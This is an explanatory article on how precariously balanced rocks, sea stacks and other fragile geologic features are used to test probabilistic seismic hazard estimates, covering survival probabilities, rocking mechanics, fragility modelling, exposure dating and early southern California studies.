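# Balanced rocks and other fragile geological features as evidence against seismic hazard estimates

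## What a seismic hazard estimate claims and how an unbroken rock can contradict it

Fragile geologic features are natural structures that strong earthquake shaking would have damaged or destroyed. The best known are precariously balanced rocks, which are boulders that rest on a pedestal but are detached from it. Others include sea stacks, natural arches, cliffs and cavities inside volcanic rock. Since the early 1990s seismologists have used such features to test estimates of seismic hazard, which is how often the ground at a given place shakes with a given strength. If an estimate implies that shaking strong enough to topple a certain boulder comes about once in a thousand years, but the boulder has stood for ten thousand, then either the estimate is too high or the boulder has survived by a very unlikely chance.

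The argument matters because hazard estimates cover much longer periods than anyone has been able to observe. Designers of ordinary buildings consider shaking that occurs once in several hundred or a few thousand years. *Use of Fragile Geologic Structures as Indicators of Unexceeded Ground Motions* (Baker, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2013) reports that analysts of critical facilities must compute shaking with yearly rates from one in a million for nuclear power plants down to one in a billion for nuclear waste repositories.

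### How a hazard estimate is built

The usual method for estimating seismic hazard is probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA), which the engineer C. Allin Cornell proposed in 1968. A PSHA combines the rates of possible earthquakes with the shaking each could cause at a site to calculate how often shaking there would exceed any chosen level. *Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Baker, 2015) explains that engineers cannot simply design for a worst case, because someone can always plausibly propose a larger earthquake or stronger shaking from the same one. In the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan, instruments between 1 and 3 km from the rupture recorded values from 0.15 g to more than 1 g on one common measure of shaking, where g is the acceleration of gravity.

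Peak ground acceleration (PGA) is the greatest acceleration the ground reaches during shaking, in units of g. Peak ground velocity (PGV) is the greatest speed it reaches, in centimetres or metres per second.

The analyst first lists every fault or region that could produce damaging shaking at the site. The analyst then estimates the rate of earthquakes of each size on each source, usually from the Gutenberg–Richter law, log₁₀ λ(m) = a − bm, where λ(m) is the yearly number of earthquakes larger than magnitude m and a reflects how active the source is. The value of b is typically close to 1, so earthquakes above magnitude 6 are about a tenth as common as those above magnitude 5. The size of the fault limits the magnitude. After estimating how far from the site these earthquakes would occur, the analyst applies a ground-motion model, a formula fitted to recordings of past earthquakes that gives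 the median shaking at a given magnitude and distance and the scatter around that median. Finally, the analyst multiplies the rate of each earthquake by the chance that it produces shaking above the chosen level, and adds up the results over all sources, magnitudes and distances.

Baker's simplest example shows the arithmetic. A single fault 10 km from a site produces only magnitude 6.5 earthquakes, one every hundred years on average. An old and deliberately simple ground-motion model gives

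ln PGA = −0.152 + 0.859M − 1.803 ln(R + 25),

with M the magnitude and R the distance in kilometres, which for this fault means a median PGA of 0.376 g. Half of the earthquakes shake the site harder than that. The logarithm of PGA scatters around its median in a normal, bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 0.57, so PGA itself is "lognormal". A PGA of 1 g lies 1.72 standard deviations above the median, and about 4.4% of the earthquakes exceed it. With 0.01 earthquakes a year, the annual rate of exceedance for 1 g is 0.00044. The same sum for many levels, plotted as annual rate of exceedance against strength of shaking, is the hazard curve. If there is a second fault, 20 km away, with a magnitude 7.5 earthquake every 500 years, its contribution of about 0.0003 a year at 1 g is simply added on.

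A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so the hazard curve has none either. For the first fault, the same calculation gives 2 g about once in 60,000 years and 3 g about once in 750,000. Real analyses also produce extreme values. Baker and Abrahamson's group cite the 1998 PSHA for the planned nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, whose mean curve reaches a PGA of 11 g at a rate of 10⁻⁸ a year. No instrument has ever recorded a PGA that high in an earthquake. Ground motion must have some physical limit, since rock shatters before it can transmit arbitrarily strong waves, but Baker judges that this limit doesn't matter in practice for ordinary buildings and bridges.

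Seismologists call the scatter in the ground-motion model aleatory variability. Two earthquakes of the same magnitude at the same distance shake a site differently, and the analyst treats the difference as part of the process. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about which model is right. For example, nobody knows exactly how large an earthquake a fault can produce, or which ground-motion model best describes the region. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Recommendations for PSHA* attributes disagreement among experts to this uncertainty, since the data often allow several interpretations. Analysts represent epistemic uncertainty with a logic tree, a set of alternative models weighted by how strongly the analyst believes each one. Every path through the tree gives its own hazard curve, and the mean hazard curve is the weighted average of these curves. Fractile curves show the spread.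 At each level of shaking, half of the weight lies below the 50th fractile and 95% below the 95th.

The mean rate can be well above the rates that carry most of the tree's weight. In an invented example, three branches put the rate of some damaging level of shaking at 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.001 a year, with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The mean is 0.00033 a year, and the last branch contributes 60% of it despite having only a fifth of the weight. Evidence against the high branches can therefore lower the mean considerably.

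Estimates also change as models are revised. *Evaluating the U.S. Geological Survey’s earthquake shaking hazard forecasts* (Jaiswal, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) compares the shaking that successive versions of the national model for the conterminous United States give a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. The 2018 model put 111.8 million people in areas where that shaking would be "very strong" or worse, and the 2023 model puts 159.2 million in such areas.

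### Why a century of instruments cannot check it

The return period is the average time between exceedances, and it is the inverse of the annual rate of exceedance. Bard, Beauval and Scotti (2005) give two common design levels: for a conventional building, shaking with a 10% chance of exceedance in 50 years (a return period of 475 years), and for a nuclear site, shaking with a 0.5% chance in 50 years (a return period of 10,000 years). The conversion assumes a Poisson process, in which exceedances occur independently at a constant average rate. The chance of at least one in t years is then 1 − exp(−t/T), where T is the return period. The chance of no exceedance during one full return period is therefore 37%.

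Tasan, Beauval and colleagues (2014), in *Testing PSHA*, put seismology's observation window at roughly 100 years, and most individual sites have had an instrument for far less time. A century of recording has a 1% chance of capturing the 10,000-year shaking at a site. If the true rate were ten times higher than the estimate, the chance would still be below 10%. A century without that shaking is therefore likely whether the estimated rate is correct, ten times too low or ten times too high, so it would not reveal an error of that size in either direction.

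Beauval, Bard and colleagues (2008), in *Can Strong-Motion Observations be Used to Constrain Probabilistic Seismic-Hazard Estimates?*, calculated how many years of recording are needed to estimate how often a given level of shaking is exceeded, assuming a Poisson process. After N exceedances, the relative error in the estimated rate is 1/√N, so an error of 20% takes 25 exceedances. That means about 12,000 years of recording for a return period of 475 years, and 250,000 years for a return period of 10,000, whether the region is active or quiet. For actual stations of the French network, the best they could do was a 30% error for accelerations between 0.0001 and 0.001 g, which nobody would feel as dangerous. Stations in Greece and California with longer records in more active regions reached 0.1 g. It is an open question whether a model that agrees with the records at such low levels is also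 right about strong shaking.

Historical accounts of felt shaking extend the period of observation, and Rey et al. (2017), in *Do French macroseismic intensity observations agree with expectations*, describe studies that convert such accounts into accelerations or compare them directly with hazard curves. These accounts add centuries, but the test needs many thousands of years. This reasoning also assumes a constant rate. Beauval (2011) points out that a model in which the rate changes with time would be even harder to test.

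Marzocchi (2024) distinguishes validation from consistency, which testers tend to confuse. Validating a hazard model means comparing it with independent data that its builders never used. Checking its consistency means testing only whether it can explain past observations, which may include those used to build it. A boulder that was not used to build the model provides independent data, and its record can be a hundred times longer than the instrumental record.

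### Features that strong shaking would have broken

The Harvard geologist Nathaniel Shaler suggested in an 1890 book that such boulders show that no strong earthquake has recently struck nearby. *Gauging Earthquake Hazards with Precariously Balanced Rocks* (American Scientist, 2007), by the seismologist James Brune and his co-authors, recounts how the quantitative work started about a century later. Around 1991 Brune came upon balanced rocks near Yucca Mountain while looking for places to install seismometers. He later heard a talk on desert varnish, a dark coating that forms on rock surfaces exposed for thousands of years, and realised that the balanced rocks had it.

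Balanced rocks begin underground, where water seeps along fractures in bedrock and rots the stone next to them, leaving sounder blocks in between. Erosion then lowers the ground and removes the rotted stone, leaving the blocks standing, sometimes in stacks. In a desert they can stand for thousands of years. *American Scientist* reports that the dated rocks in the Mojave Desert and near Yucca Mountain are more than 10,500 years old, and several are more than 30,000. Ages vary more among the 20 rocks in *Validation of earthquake ground-motion models in southern California, USA*, which range from about 1,000 to about 50,000 years old.

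Other features fill in where balanced rocks are missing, or bear on other stretches of time:

- **Sea stacks** are pillars of rock that the sea has cut off from a coast. *Survey of fragile geologic features and their quasi-static earthquake ground-motion constraints* (2022) documents 58 fragile features in southern Oregon and singles out the stacks as useful, being often tall and thin as well as widespread. The Pacific Northwest has had no great subduction earthquake in written history, so geological evidence counts for more there.
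- **Hoodoos** are spires of soft rock. They erode fast, which leaves their ages very uncertain. Anooshehpoor, Brune and colleagues (2013), in *Constraints on Ground Accelerations Inferred from Unfractured Hoodoos near the Garlock Fault*, studied two of them in California and argue that they can still limit the shaking in recent large earthquakes.
- **Natural arches, bridges and steep cliffs** belong to the class for the same reason as the spires: strong enough shaking would bring them down.
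- **Lithophysae** are cavities that gas left in volcanic tuff as it cooled. Those beneath Yucca Mountain are 12.8 million years old and have been breakable for practically all of that time. Their walls need much stronger shaking to crack than a balanced rock needs to fall, so they test a different part of the hazard curve.

Hazard modellers have made little use of three decades of research on fragile geological features, according to *Evaluation of seismic hazard models with fragile geologic features* (Stirling, Oskin and colleagues, 2021), an overview of a 2019 workshop.

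### The inference from survival

Let r be the yearly rate of shaking that would destroy a particular feature. For small r, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − r. If the years are independent and r stays the same, the chance of getting through T years is (1 − r) multiplied by itself T times, which is very nearly

P(survival) = exp(−rT).

If a hazard curve puts the rate of shaking strong enough to topple a certain rock at r = 0.001 a year, and the rock has been fragile for T = 10,000 years, it should have undergone such shaking ten times on average. Its chance of still standing is exp(−10), or about one in 22,000. The table gives the chance of survival for other values of r and T. Its first row also gives the chance that a century of instrumental records would contain no such shaking.

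| Time without destructive shaking | Return period 1,000 years | Return period 10,000 years | Return period 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 years | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 years | 0.00005 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 30,000 years | about 10⁻¹³ | 0.05 | 0.74 |

The formula can also run backwards. Choose a survival probability below which one would no longer believe the hazard curve; 5% is customary. Setting exp(−rT) = 0.05 gives rT = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, and so

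r < 3/T, approximately.

If a rock has been fragile for 10,000 years, the rate of destructive shaking, r, is limited to 0.0003 a year, a return period of at least about 3,300 years. At any higher rate, the rock would have less than a 5% chance of still being there. To contradict an estimate at this level, a rock must have been fragile for about three times as long as the estimated return period. A 10,000-year-old boulder therefore does not contradict an estimate that destructive shaking occurs once in 10,000 years.

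This works only if three things are known, and the first is how much shaking it takes to topple the rock. Shaking of a given strength does not always topple a given rock, so r combines how often the ground shakes with how likely the rock is to fall. *American Scientist* works through a case near Palmdale, California, 18 km from the San Andreas fault. Suppose large earthquakes strike there every 200 years and the rocks have stood for 10,000 years, through 50 such earthquakes. If each earthquake had an even chance of toppling a certain boulder, the boulder's chance of surviving all 50 would be about one in 10¹⁵. With a one-in-ten chance of toppling per earthquake, its chance of survival is still below 1%. Survival becomes more likely than not only when the chance of toppling drops to around one in a hundred. The boulder's survival therefore limits how hard those earthquakes can have shaken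 the site, but the limit is only as good as the tests and simulations used to estimate how much shaking the boulder can withstand.

The age T in the formula is the fragility age, which is how long the feature has been as easy to break as it is now. T can be much shorter than the age of the rock, or even than the time since erosion uncovered it, and halving T doubles the permitted rate.

Finally, the bound assumes a constant rate. If r has varied, rT becomes the sum of the rates for each year, and 3/T limits only their average. A fault that was quiet for most of the last 10,000 years but is active now would satisfy the bound and still be more dangerous than the bound suggests. The simple formula also ignores selection, since geologists can examine only the rocks that did not fall.

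Survival is most probable when r is zero, so a standing rock can never show that an estimate is too low, and the upper bound of 3/T is not a best guess at the true rate. Stronger shaking is always rarer than weaker shaking, so a cap on the rate of shaking that would surely break the rock also caps the rate of anything stronger, but not the rate of weaker shaking.

Seismologists use the survival probability in two ways. In a hypothesis test, they assume the hazard curve is correct and reject it if the feature's chance of survival under that curve is below 5%. Baker and colleagues take this approach, but call the threshold somewhat arbitrary and note that 1% or 10% would also work. In the Bayesian approach, used in *San Andreas fault earthquake hazard model validation using probabilistic analysis* (Rood, Stafford and Rood, 2024), the survival probability is a likelihood that multiplies each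 model's prior weight, and no threshold is needed. In the invented logic tree with rates of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.001 a year, a rock that has been fragile for 10,000 years has survival probabilities of 0.37, 0.14 and 0.00005 under the three branches. Testing each branch separately, as in *Earthquake hazard assessment uncertainty reduced by fragile geologic features* (Caklais, Rood and colleagues, 2020), removes the third branch and leaves the other two in their old proportion, so the mean rate falls from 0.00033 to 0.00016. Bayesian updating nearly removes the third branch and also shifts weight from the second to the first, which ends up with 62%, so the mean falls to 0.00014. Testing only the original mean rate would reject it, at a survival probability of 3.7%, even though branches with 80% of the weight pass when tested separately.

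## Measuring how much shaking a rock can survive and how long it has stood

Seismologists calculate r, the yearly rate of shaking that would topple a rock, by combining the hazard curve with the rock's chance of falling. They work out that chance from mechanics, shake tables and computer simulation. They obtain T, the fragility age, by dating the surfaces of the rock and its pedestal.

If researchers underestimate a rock's strength or overestimate how long it has been fragile, their bound on past shaking will be too strict and can rule out a correct hazard estimate. The opposite errors make the bound too loose, so it can fail to rule out an incorrect estimate but won't rule out a correct one.

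### The acceleration that starts a rock rocking

In the simplest model, the rock is a rigid block that can tip about an edge of its base. The line from that edge to the block's centre of mass has length R, called the radius, and makes an angle α, called the slenderness angle, with the vertical. For a rectangular block 2b wide and 2h high, R = √(b² + h²) and tan α = b/h, so a tall, thin block has a small α.

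Suppose the ground accelerates sideways at a rate a. Relative to the ground, the block behaves as if a force ma pushed on its centre of mass in the opposite direction, where m is its mass. The turning effect of this force about the edge is maR cos α. The block's weight resists with a turning effect of mgR sin α. The block starts to lift when

maR cos α > mgR sin α, which means a > g tan α.

Seismologists call g tan α the quasi-static threshold, because an acceleration that rose slowly past this level and stayed there would topple the block. For α = 0.25 radians, or about 14 degrees, the threshold is about 0.26 g. A rectangular block with this angle is nearly four times as tall as it is wide. Mass and size cancel out of the formula, so a brick and a boulder of the same shape have the same threshold.

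To find α and R for a boulder, researchers need a three-dimensional model of it. For *Earthquake Hazard Uncertainties Improved Using Precariously Balanced Rocks* (2020), Rood, Rood and colleagues photographed seven rocks on the coast of central California from every available angle, and software located points on each rock to within about 1%. The team joined the points into a surface by hand, because automatic routines were inaccurate for such complex shapes, and calculated the centre of mass. They then searched along the contact between rock and pedestal for the point with the smallest α, where the rock tips most easily. Models made this way match a rock's true volume to within a few percent. The contact is harder to measure than the volume because most of it lies under the rock and photographs show only its rim.

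A boulder with a different α on each side is harder to topple than a symmetrical boulder whose α equals the smaller of the two, because the larger angle damps the rocking. Some boulders stand against an outcrop and can fall only away from it.

In 1996, Brune classified rocks as precarious if they would topple at 0.1 to 0.3 g and semi-precarious if they would topple at 0.3 to 0.5 g.

### Why a rocking block may not fall

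The engineer George Housner worked out what happens after lift-off in a 1963 paper on top-heavy structures in earthquakes. Let θ be the angle through which the block has tilted, and A the ground acceleration in the direction that tips it further. While the block turns about one edge, its angular acceleration is

p² [(A/g) cos(α − θ) − sin(α − θ)], where p = √(3g/4R) for a rectangular block.

At θ = 0 this is positive only if A exceeds g tan α, which is the quasi-static threshold again. As the block tilts, its weight resists the motion less, and the resistance falls to zero at θ = α, when the centre of mass is directly above the edge. To fall, the block has to get past this point, which means raising its centre of mass by R(1 − cos α), or about 3 cm for R = 1 m and α = 0.25. Earthquake shaking reverses direction many times, and if the push ends before the block has gained enough energy, the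 block drops back onto its base.

It is possible to calculate how long a push must last. If a constant acceleration A acts on a slender block for a time t and then stops, the small-angle form of Housner's equation gives the shortest push that topples it:

t = (1/p) ln[A/(A − αg)].

The table applies this formula to three blocks of the same shape, all with α = 0.25.

| Constant acceleration | R = 0.25 m | R = 1 m | R = 4 m |
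|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 g | 0.33 s | 0.66 s | 1.32 s |
| 0.5 g | 0.13 s | 0.26 s | 0.51 s |
| 1 g | 0.05 s | 0.11 s | 0.21 s |

A block four times as large needs a push twice as long to topple, because p is inversely proportional to the square root of R. At 1 g, nearly four times the threshold, the largest of these blocks survives a push shorter than a fifth of a second. The quasi-static threshold is the acceleration at which rocking can begin, so treating it as the toppling strength can make a large boulder look much weaker than it is.

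Housner made two mistakes here, according to *Rocking of rigid blocks* (Charalampakis, Tsiatas and Tsopelas, 2021). His solution for a constant push was wrong, although his reasoning about energy was right. For a push shaped like half a sine wave, he assumed that a block on the verge of toppling reaches θ = α just as the push ends. A block can still be short of that angle when the push ends and topple on its own momentum, so Housner's condition overestimated the shaking needed.

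A rocking block loses energy each time it drops back and hits its base. In Housner's model, each impact multiplies the speed of rotation by 1 − (3/2) sin² α. With α = 0.25 this factor is 0.91, so the block loses about 18% of its energy, and squatter blocks lose more. Charalampakis and colleagues point out that a pebble under the rock or a flaw in the contact can change the loss considerably.

The next pulse of the earthquake may then add to the rocking or work against it, depending on when it arrives. Even with a single cycle of shaking, a somewhat stronger pulse can leave a block standing when a weaker one would topple it. Charalampakis and colleagues calculated which combinations of acceleration and frequency would topple a block about 11 m tall with a slenderness angle of 10 degrees. They found a narrow strip of combinations that leave it standing, between combinations that topple it.

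### Fragility as a probability

Because the outcome depends on such details, no single acceleration separates survival from toppling. Researchers instead describe a rock with a fragility function, which gives its probability of toppling for shaking of a given strength. They usually measure that strength with two numbers. Peak ground acceleration (PGA) indicates whether the rock will start rocking. Peak ground velocity (PGV) divided by PGA has units of time and indicates roughly how long the ground pushes in one direction.

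For a constant push starting from rest, PGV/PGA equals the duration of the push. For a smooth pulse in which the ground moves out and back once at frequency f, PGV/PGA = 1/(2πf). *Shakebot* (Chen, Keating and colleagues, 2022) uses this relation to program a small shake table. For such a pulse, a PGV/PGA of 0.1 seconds corresponds to a frequency of 1.6 cycles a second and a duration of 0.63 seconds. Two earthquakes with the same PGA of 0.5 g can differ greatly in their chance of toppling a large boulder if one has short pulses and the other has long ones.

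The fragility function is usually logistic, P = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z increases with both PGA and PGV/PGA. The analyst multiplies the yearly rate of each combination of PGA and PGV/PGA by P, the chance that it topples the rock, and adds the products to get r.

An invented example shows how assuming a single toppling threshold can change the result. Suppose a hazard model predicts shaking between 0.3 and 0.5 g at a rate of 0.001 a year and stronger shaking at 0.0002 a year. If a rock topples in 30% of the weaker events and 80% of the stronger ones, its toppling rate r is 0.0003 + 0.00016 = 0.00046 a year. Its chance of surviving 5,000 years is then 10%, so the hazard model passes a test at the 5% level. An analyst who assumed that the rock falls whenever PGA exceeds 0.3 g would calculate r as 0.0012 a year and the chance of survival as 0.25%, and would reject the model.

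The difference is as large for some real rocks. Rood and colleagues used the older method to calculate a single toppling acceleration of 0.23 g for the most fragile of their seven rocks. The fragility function gave an even chance of toppling at 0.45 g. They allowed for error in this median with a range of 0.27 to 0.74 g, which is entirely above the older threshold. They assumed the width of the range because they had no direct way to measure the uncertainty for this rock.

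### Tests on shake tables and in simulation

The commonly used fragility functions are based on experiments and calculations by Matthew Purvance, Abdolrasool Anooshehpoor and James Brune. *Overturning of Freestanding Blocks Exposed to Earthquake Excitations 2* (2006) describes their tests on a large shake table at the University of Nevada, Reno. The objects they tested were between about 20 and 120 cm high, some twice as tall as they were wide and others ten times. The table moved back and forth along one line, following acceleration records that the researchers had scaled up or down. They started at a peak acceleration of 0.1 g and increased it until every object had fallen three times.

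Two years later Purvance, Anooshehpoor and Brune (2008), in *Freestanding block overturning fragilities*, calculated fragilities for larger blocks, from 0.54 to 3.6 m high, including asymmetrical ones. They also checked these calculations against shake-table experiments. Their model is essentially Housner's, in which a rigid, two-dimensional block rocks on two points without sliding or bouncing.

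Real rocks are three-dimensional, so they can twist or roll along the edge of their base. A cup that is tipped slightly and released usually comes down and then rises to one side instead of directly opposite. *Response of 3D Free Axisymmetrical Rigid Objects under Seismic Excitations* (Li and Shi, 2008) works out the equations for a cylinder. For simple pulses, the smallest acceleration that toppled it was nearly the same in two and three dimensions at most frequencies. With the ground motion recorded at El Centro, California, in 1940, the two models behaved quite differently, and vertical shaking mattered more than earlier two-dimensional work had suggested. The shake-table experiments at Reno showed that a two-dimensional model generally underestimates how much an object rocks, so a bound based on such a model is more likely to be too loose than too strict.

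Computers can simulate the full shape of a rock, but the usual technique, the discrete element method, is slow because it recalculates the forces wherever two bodies touch at very small time steps. Since 2024 a team led by Zhiang Chen has instead used a physics engine, software for games and robotics that computes how solid objects move and collide. The team calls its simulator the Virtual Shake Robot.

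McPhillips and Chen (2026), in *Validating Physics-engine Simulations of Precariously Balanced Rocks for Hazards Applications*, simulated 312 shake-table runs that Kari Klaboe and colleagues had published in 2018. The runs used five concrete blocks and scaled records from six earthquakes. In 75% of them, the simulated and real blocks either both toppled or both stood. Most of the mismatches came at strengths of shaking where earlier fragility models give an intermediate chance of toppling. In that range, small details decide whether a block falls, so even a good simulation will get many individual runs wrong. Mismatches have little effect on a fragility function if the simulated block wrongly falls about as often as it wrongly stands. If one kind of error were more common, it would shift the function, and a 75% agreement rate can't rule that out.

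In *Fragility Modeling of Precariously Balanced Rocks*, Chen, Mahalle and colleagues (2026) compared a second version of the simulator with tests on a natural rock. Khalid Saifullah and Christine Wittich had shaken the rock, which is 0.8 m high and weighs 354 kg, with 582 scaled earthquake records. Chen's team adjusted five properties of the simulated contact, one after another, until the results matched the tests as closely as possible. The simulator then gave the right outcome in 88% of runs, compared with 87% for the discrete element method.

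The physics engine was also far faster than the discrete element method. For one record of the 1992 Landers earthquake, scaled to 0.6 g, it took 4.3 seconds instead of 13 hours. For a simple rectangular block, the gain was smaller but still at least a hundredfold. The speed matters because calculating a fragility function requires hundreds of simulated earthquakes, and showing how uncertainty about the contact affects the function requires hundreds more for each set of assumptions.

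Chen and colleagues also report that the simulator reproduced 85% of the real topplings, and that 87% of the topplings it predicted had really happened. Overall, the simulated rock therefore fell only about 2% less often than the real one. Near the boundary between standing and falling, however, it tended to fall too readily when PGA was low and to stand too often when PGV/PGA was low. The resulting bound could therefore be too loose at a site where most of the hazard comes from short, sharp shaking, which has a low PGV/PGA.

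Friction had the largest consistent effect. When the team raised the friction between rock and pedestal, weaker shaking was enough to topple the rock, because a rock that can slide a little loses energy that would otherwise go into rocking. The standard two-dimensional model doesn't allow sliding, which makes the rock too easy to topple, while leaving out the third dimension has the opposite effect. Nobody has shown that the two errors cancel for any given rock. The bounciness of the contact and its resistance to twisting made little difference. Changing its stiffness or damping made the rock easier to topple in some cases and harder in others.

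These results come from one rock on a table that moved along one line. Chen and colleagues used the same 582 records to tune the simulator and to score it, so the 88% partly measures how well they could fit the data. One of the fitted values also looks strangely low. The bounciness of the simulated contact is 0.12, while other researchers' rocking experiments usually give 0.5 to 0.8. The team suggests that the rock's irregular base absorbed energy, perhaps by crushing at the points of contact. If the low value instead compensates for an error elsewhere in the simulation, it may not suit a differently shaped boulder.

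In the newest work, researchers try to measure whole populations of rocks at once. Chen, Arrowsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Mapping and Physics-Engine-Based Fragility Modeling of Precariously Balanced Rocks*, combined drone photographs with laser scans from drones and hand-held instruments at sites in Arizona and the southern Sierra Nevada. Their software finds freestanding rocks and separates each from its support, with some human guidance on where the two touch. It then estimates each rock's smallest contact angle and the acceleration that would overturn it.

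### Dating an exposed surface

In many studies of Californian rocks, researchers had no dates for individual boulders and assumed the boulders had been fragile for 10,000 years. Where researchers have measured ages, they have used two main methods.

The older dating method relies on rock varnish, a coating that grows in microscopic layers whose composition depends on how wet the climate was. An analyst can match the sequence of layers with varnish on surfaces of known age. This gives a minimum age for the surface, because varnish starts to form only after the surface is exposed, and wind or flaking can remove it later.

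The newer method relies on cosmic rays, high-energy particles that reach the ground from space. When they strike quartz, they occasionally turn an oxygen atom into beryllium-10, a rare isotope with a half-life of about 1.4 million years. Over tens of thousands of years hardly any of it decays. If a surface was suddenly exposed, contained no beryllium-10 beforehand and has not eroded since, its age is

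t = N/P,

where N is the number of beryllium-10 atoms per gram of quartz and P is the number that cosmic rays add each year. At a rate of 5 atoms a year, a concentration of 100,000 atoms per gram means an age of 20,000 years. Laboratories can measure other isotopes in a similar way.

*Dating previously balanced rocks in seismically active parts of California and Nevada* (1998) used varnish for minimum ages and one of these isotopes, chlorine-36, for maximum ages. The minimum is the safer choice for testing a hazard curve, but it applies only to the surface under the varnish. The top of a boulder may have been exposed and gathering varnish long before the soil around its base washed away, so only varnish close to the contact gives a minimum for how long the rock has been free to fall.

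### How long the rock has been free to fall

The same problem affects beryllium-10 more severely, because cosmic rays penetrate the ground. Rock a metre down still collects some beryllium-10, though less than rock at the surface, so a boulder that slowly emerges from the soil already contains a good deal of it by the time it is fully exposed. Rood, Anooshehpoor and colleagues (2012), in *Testing seismic hazard models with Be-10 exposure ages for precariously balanced rocks*, say that earlier cosmogenic ages were ambiguous for this reason, and because they were calculated without accounting for the way a boulder shields parts of itself from the rays.

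Suppose the ground surface drops by 5 cm every thousand years, and beryllium-10 production falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every 80 cm of soil or rotted rock. A point on the rock then emerges with as much beryllium-10 as it would collect in 80/5 = 16 thousand years at the surface. If a boulder is 2 m tall and its contact with the pedestal emerged 10,000 years ago, a sample from next to the contact gives an apparent age of 26,000 years. The top emerged 40,000 years before the contact, so a sample from there gives 66,000 years. Using the age of the top would overstate T by a factor of more than six.

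Researchers can correct for this by sampling at several heights. In the example, the two apparent ages differ by 40,000 years over 2 m, which recovers the rate of 5 cm per thousand years. At that rate, the lower sample built up beryllium-10 underground equivalent to 16,000 years of surface exposure. Subtracting this from its apparent age leaves the correct 10,000 years.

Balco, Purvance and Rood (2011), in *Exposure dating of precariously balanced rocks*, turned this idea into a practical method. They measure the isotope's concentration at several places on a boulder and compare the results with a model of how the isotope builds up before, during and after the boulder emerges. They adjust the modeled rate and timing of emergence until the calculated concentrations fit the measured ones, which shows when soil last supported the base. A three-dimensional model of the boulder accounts for the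 cosmic rays that the boulder itself blocks. They found that their example, a rock in southern California, had been fragile for 18,700 ± 2,600 years. By 2012 Rood, Anooshehpoor and their colleagues had applied the method to six more rocks near the San Andreas, San Jacinto and Elsinore faults.

The method depends on knowing correctly how the rock came to stand free, and not every balanced rock emerged from soil. At Double Rock, the coastal site in central California, neighbouring blocks fell away from old sea stacks, and Rood and colleagues (2020) dated the surfaces this exposed. A rock can also stay attached to its pedestal after the soil has gone, until weathering breaks the last connection. Even the corrected exposure age at the contact is then greater than the fragility age.

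Erosion makes a rock's exposure age too young by removing the outer layer, which holds the most beryllium-10. It can also make the boulder easier to topple over time, in which case the exposure age overstates how long the rock has been as fragile as it is now. *Age constraints on unstable landforms at a near fault site*, a study from Central Otago in New Zealand, describes rocks of this kind. In its model of how they form, the top of an outcrop breaks off as the sides weather, and the loose block then becomes more and more precarious.

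In a humid climate the change can be considerable. Stirling, Zondervan and colleagues (2009), in *Age constraints for precarious rocks in a humid-temperate environment*, inferred from 11 samples in the same region that rock surfaces there lose about half a centimetre every thousand years, or 5 cm over 10,000 years. If a boulder's centre of mass is now 1 m above its contact and 25 cm from the edge, losing 5 cm from that edge would have reduced its quasi-static threshold from 0.30 to 0.25 g.

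Heyman, Stroeven and colleagues (2011), in *Too young or too old*, compiled exposure ages for glacial boulders from around the world and concluded that many of the boulders had not been fully exposed since the ice retreated, so their ages are minimum ages for the retreat. Incomplete exposure matters less for balanced rocks, because soil deep enough to block cosmic rays usually also holds the rock up, so those years don't count toward T. Snow blocks some of the rays but gives little support, so long winters under snow would make a rock look younger than it is.

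### Which errors make a bound too strict

The table lists the main errors in shape, contact and age. The last column assumes that nothing else is wrong.

| Error | Effect on the estimate | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-static threshold used as toppling strength | Rock seems too weak | Too strict |
| Slenderness angle measured too small | Rock seems too weak | Too strict |
| Three-dimensional motion left out | Rock usually seems too strong | Too loose |
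| True contact narrower than its visible rim | Rock seems too strong | Too loose |
| Rock still partly attached to its pedestal | Rock seems too weak | Too strict |
| Friction set too high, or sliding left out | Rock seems too weak | Too strict |
| Varnish next to the contact started late | Age too short | Too loose |
| Beryllium-10 from before exposure not subtracted | Age too long | Too strict |
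| Erosion of the sampled surface ignored | Age too short | Too loose |
| Rock sturdier during part of its exposure | Age too long | Too strict |

An error in toppling strength usually changes the expected number of destructive events more than an error of the same percentage in age. That number is rT, the yearly rate of shaking strong enough to topple the rock multiplied by the rock's age, so an age that is 10% too high makes it 10% too high. Toppling strength determines r through the hazard curve, which falls steeply as shaking gets stronger. In Baker's example of a single fault, shaking above 1 g has a rate of 0.00044 a year and shaking above 0.9 g has a rate of about 0.00063, so a strength estimate that is 10% too low makes the expected number over 40% too high.

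If that hazard curve is correct, a sturdy rock that topples at 1 g and has been fragile for 6,000 years had a 7% chance of surviving, so the curve passes the test at the 5% level. Overestimating the rock's age by 10% lowers the calculated chance to 5.5%, and the curve still passes. Underestimating its toppling strength by 10% lowers the chance to 2%, and the analyst rejects a correct hazard curve.

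## Southern California: balanced rocks compared with hazard maps, 1992 to 2015

Soon after he noticed the balanced rocks near Yucca Mountain, James Brune began looking for others in southern California. A rock that has stood near the San Andreas fault for 10,000 years has been through dozens of large earthquakes, so its survival is a much stronger test of a hazard map than survival in a seismically quiet region would be. Over the next two decades, Brune and his colleagues found many rocks that should have fallen if the published maps were right. It is harder to establish why they are still standing. The maps' hazard estimates may be too high everywhere, too high only near the rocks, or based on wrong assumptions about how faults rupture.

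### Victorville and the first comparison with maps

In 1992 Brune and the geologist John Whitney published a short notice whose title asked whether balanced rocks with varnish could indicate the greatest past ground acceleration. *Precariously balanced rocks and ground-motion maps for Southern California* (Brune, 1996) was the first full application to California. It reported more than 50 precarious rocks near Victorville in the Mojave Desert, 30 km from the nearest point on the San Andreas fault. Brune compared groups of such rocks to seismoscopes, crude instruments that show only that shaking has passed a certain level. Widespread varnish suggested that many of the rocks had been in their present positions for thousands of years. He used field observations, physical models and calculations to make rough estimates of the accelerations needed to topple them.

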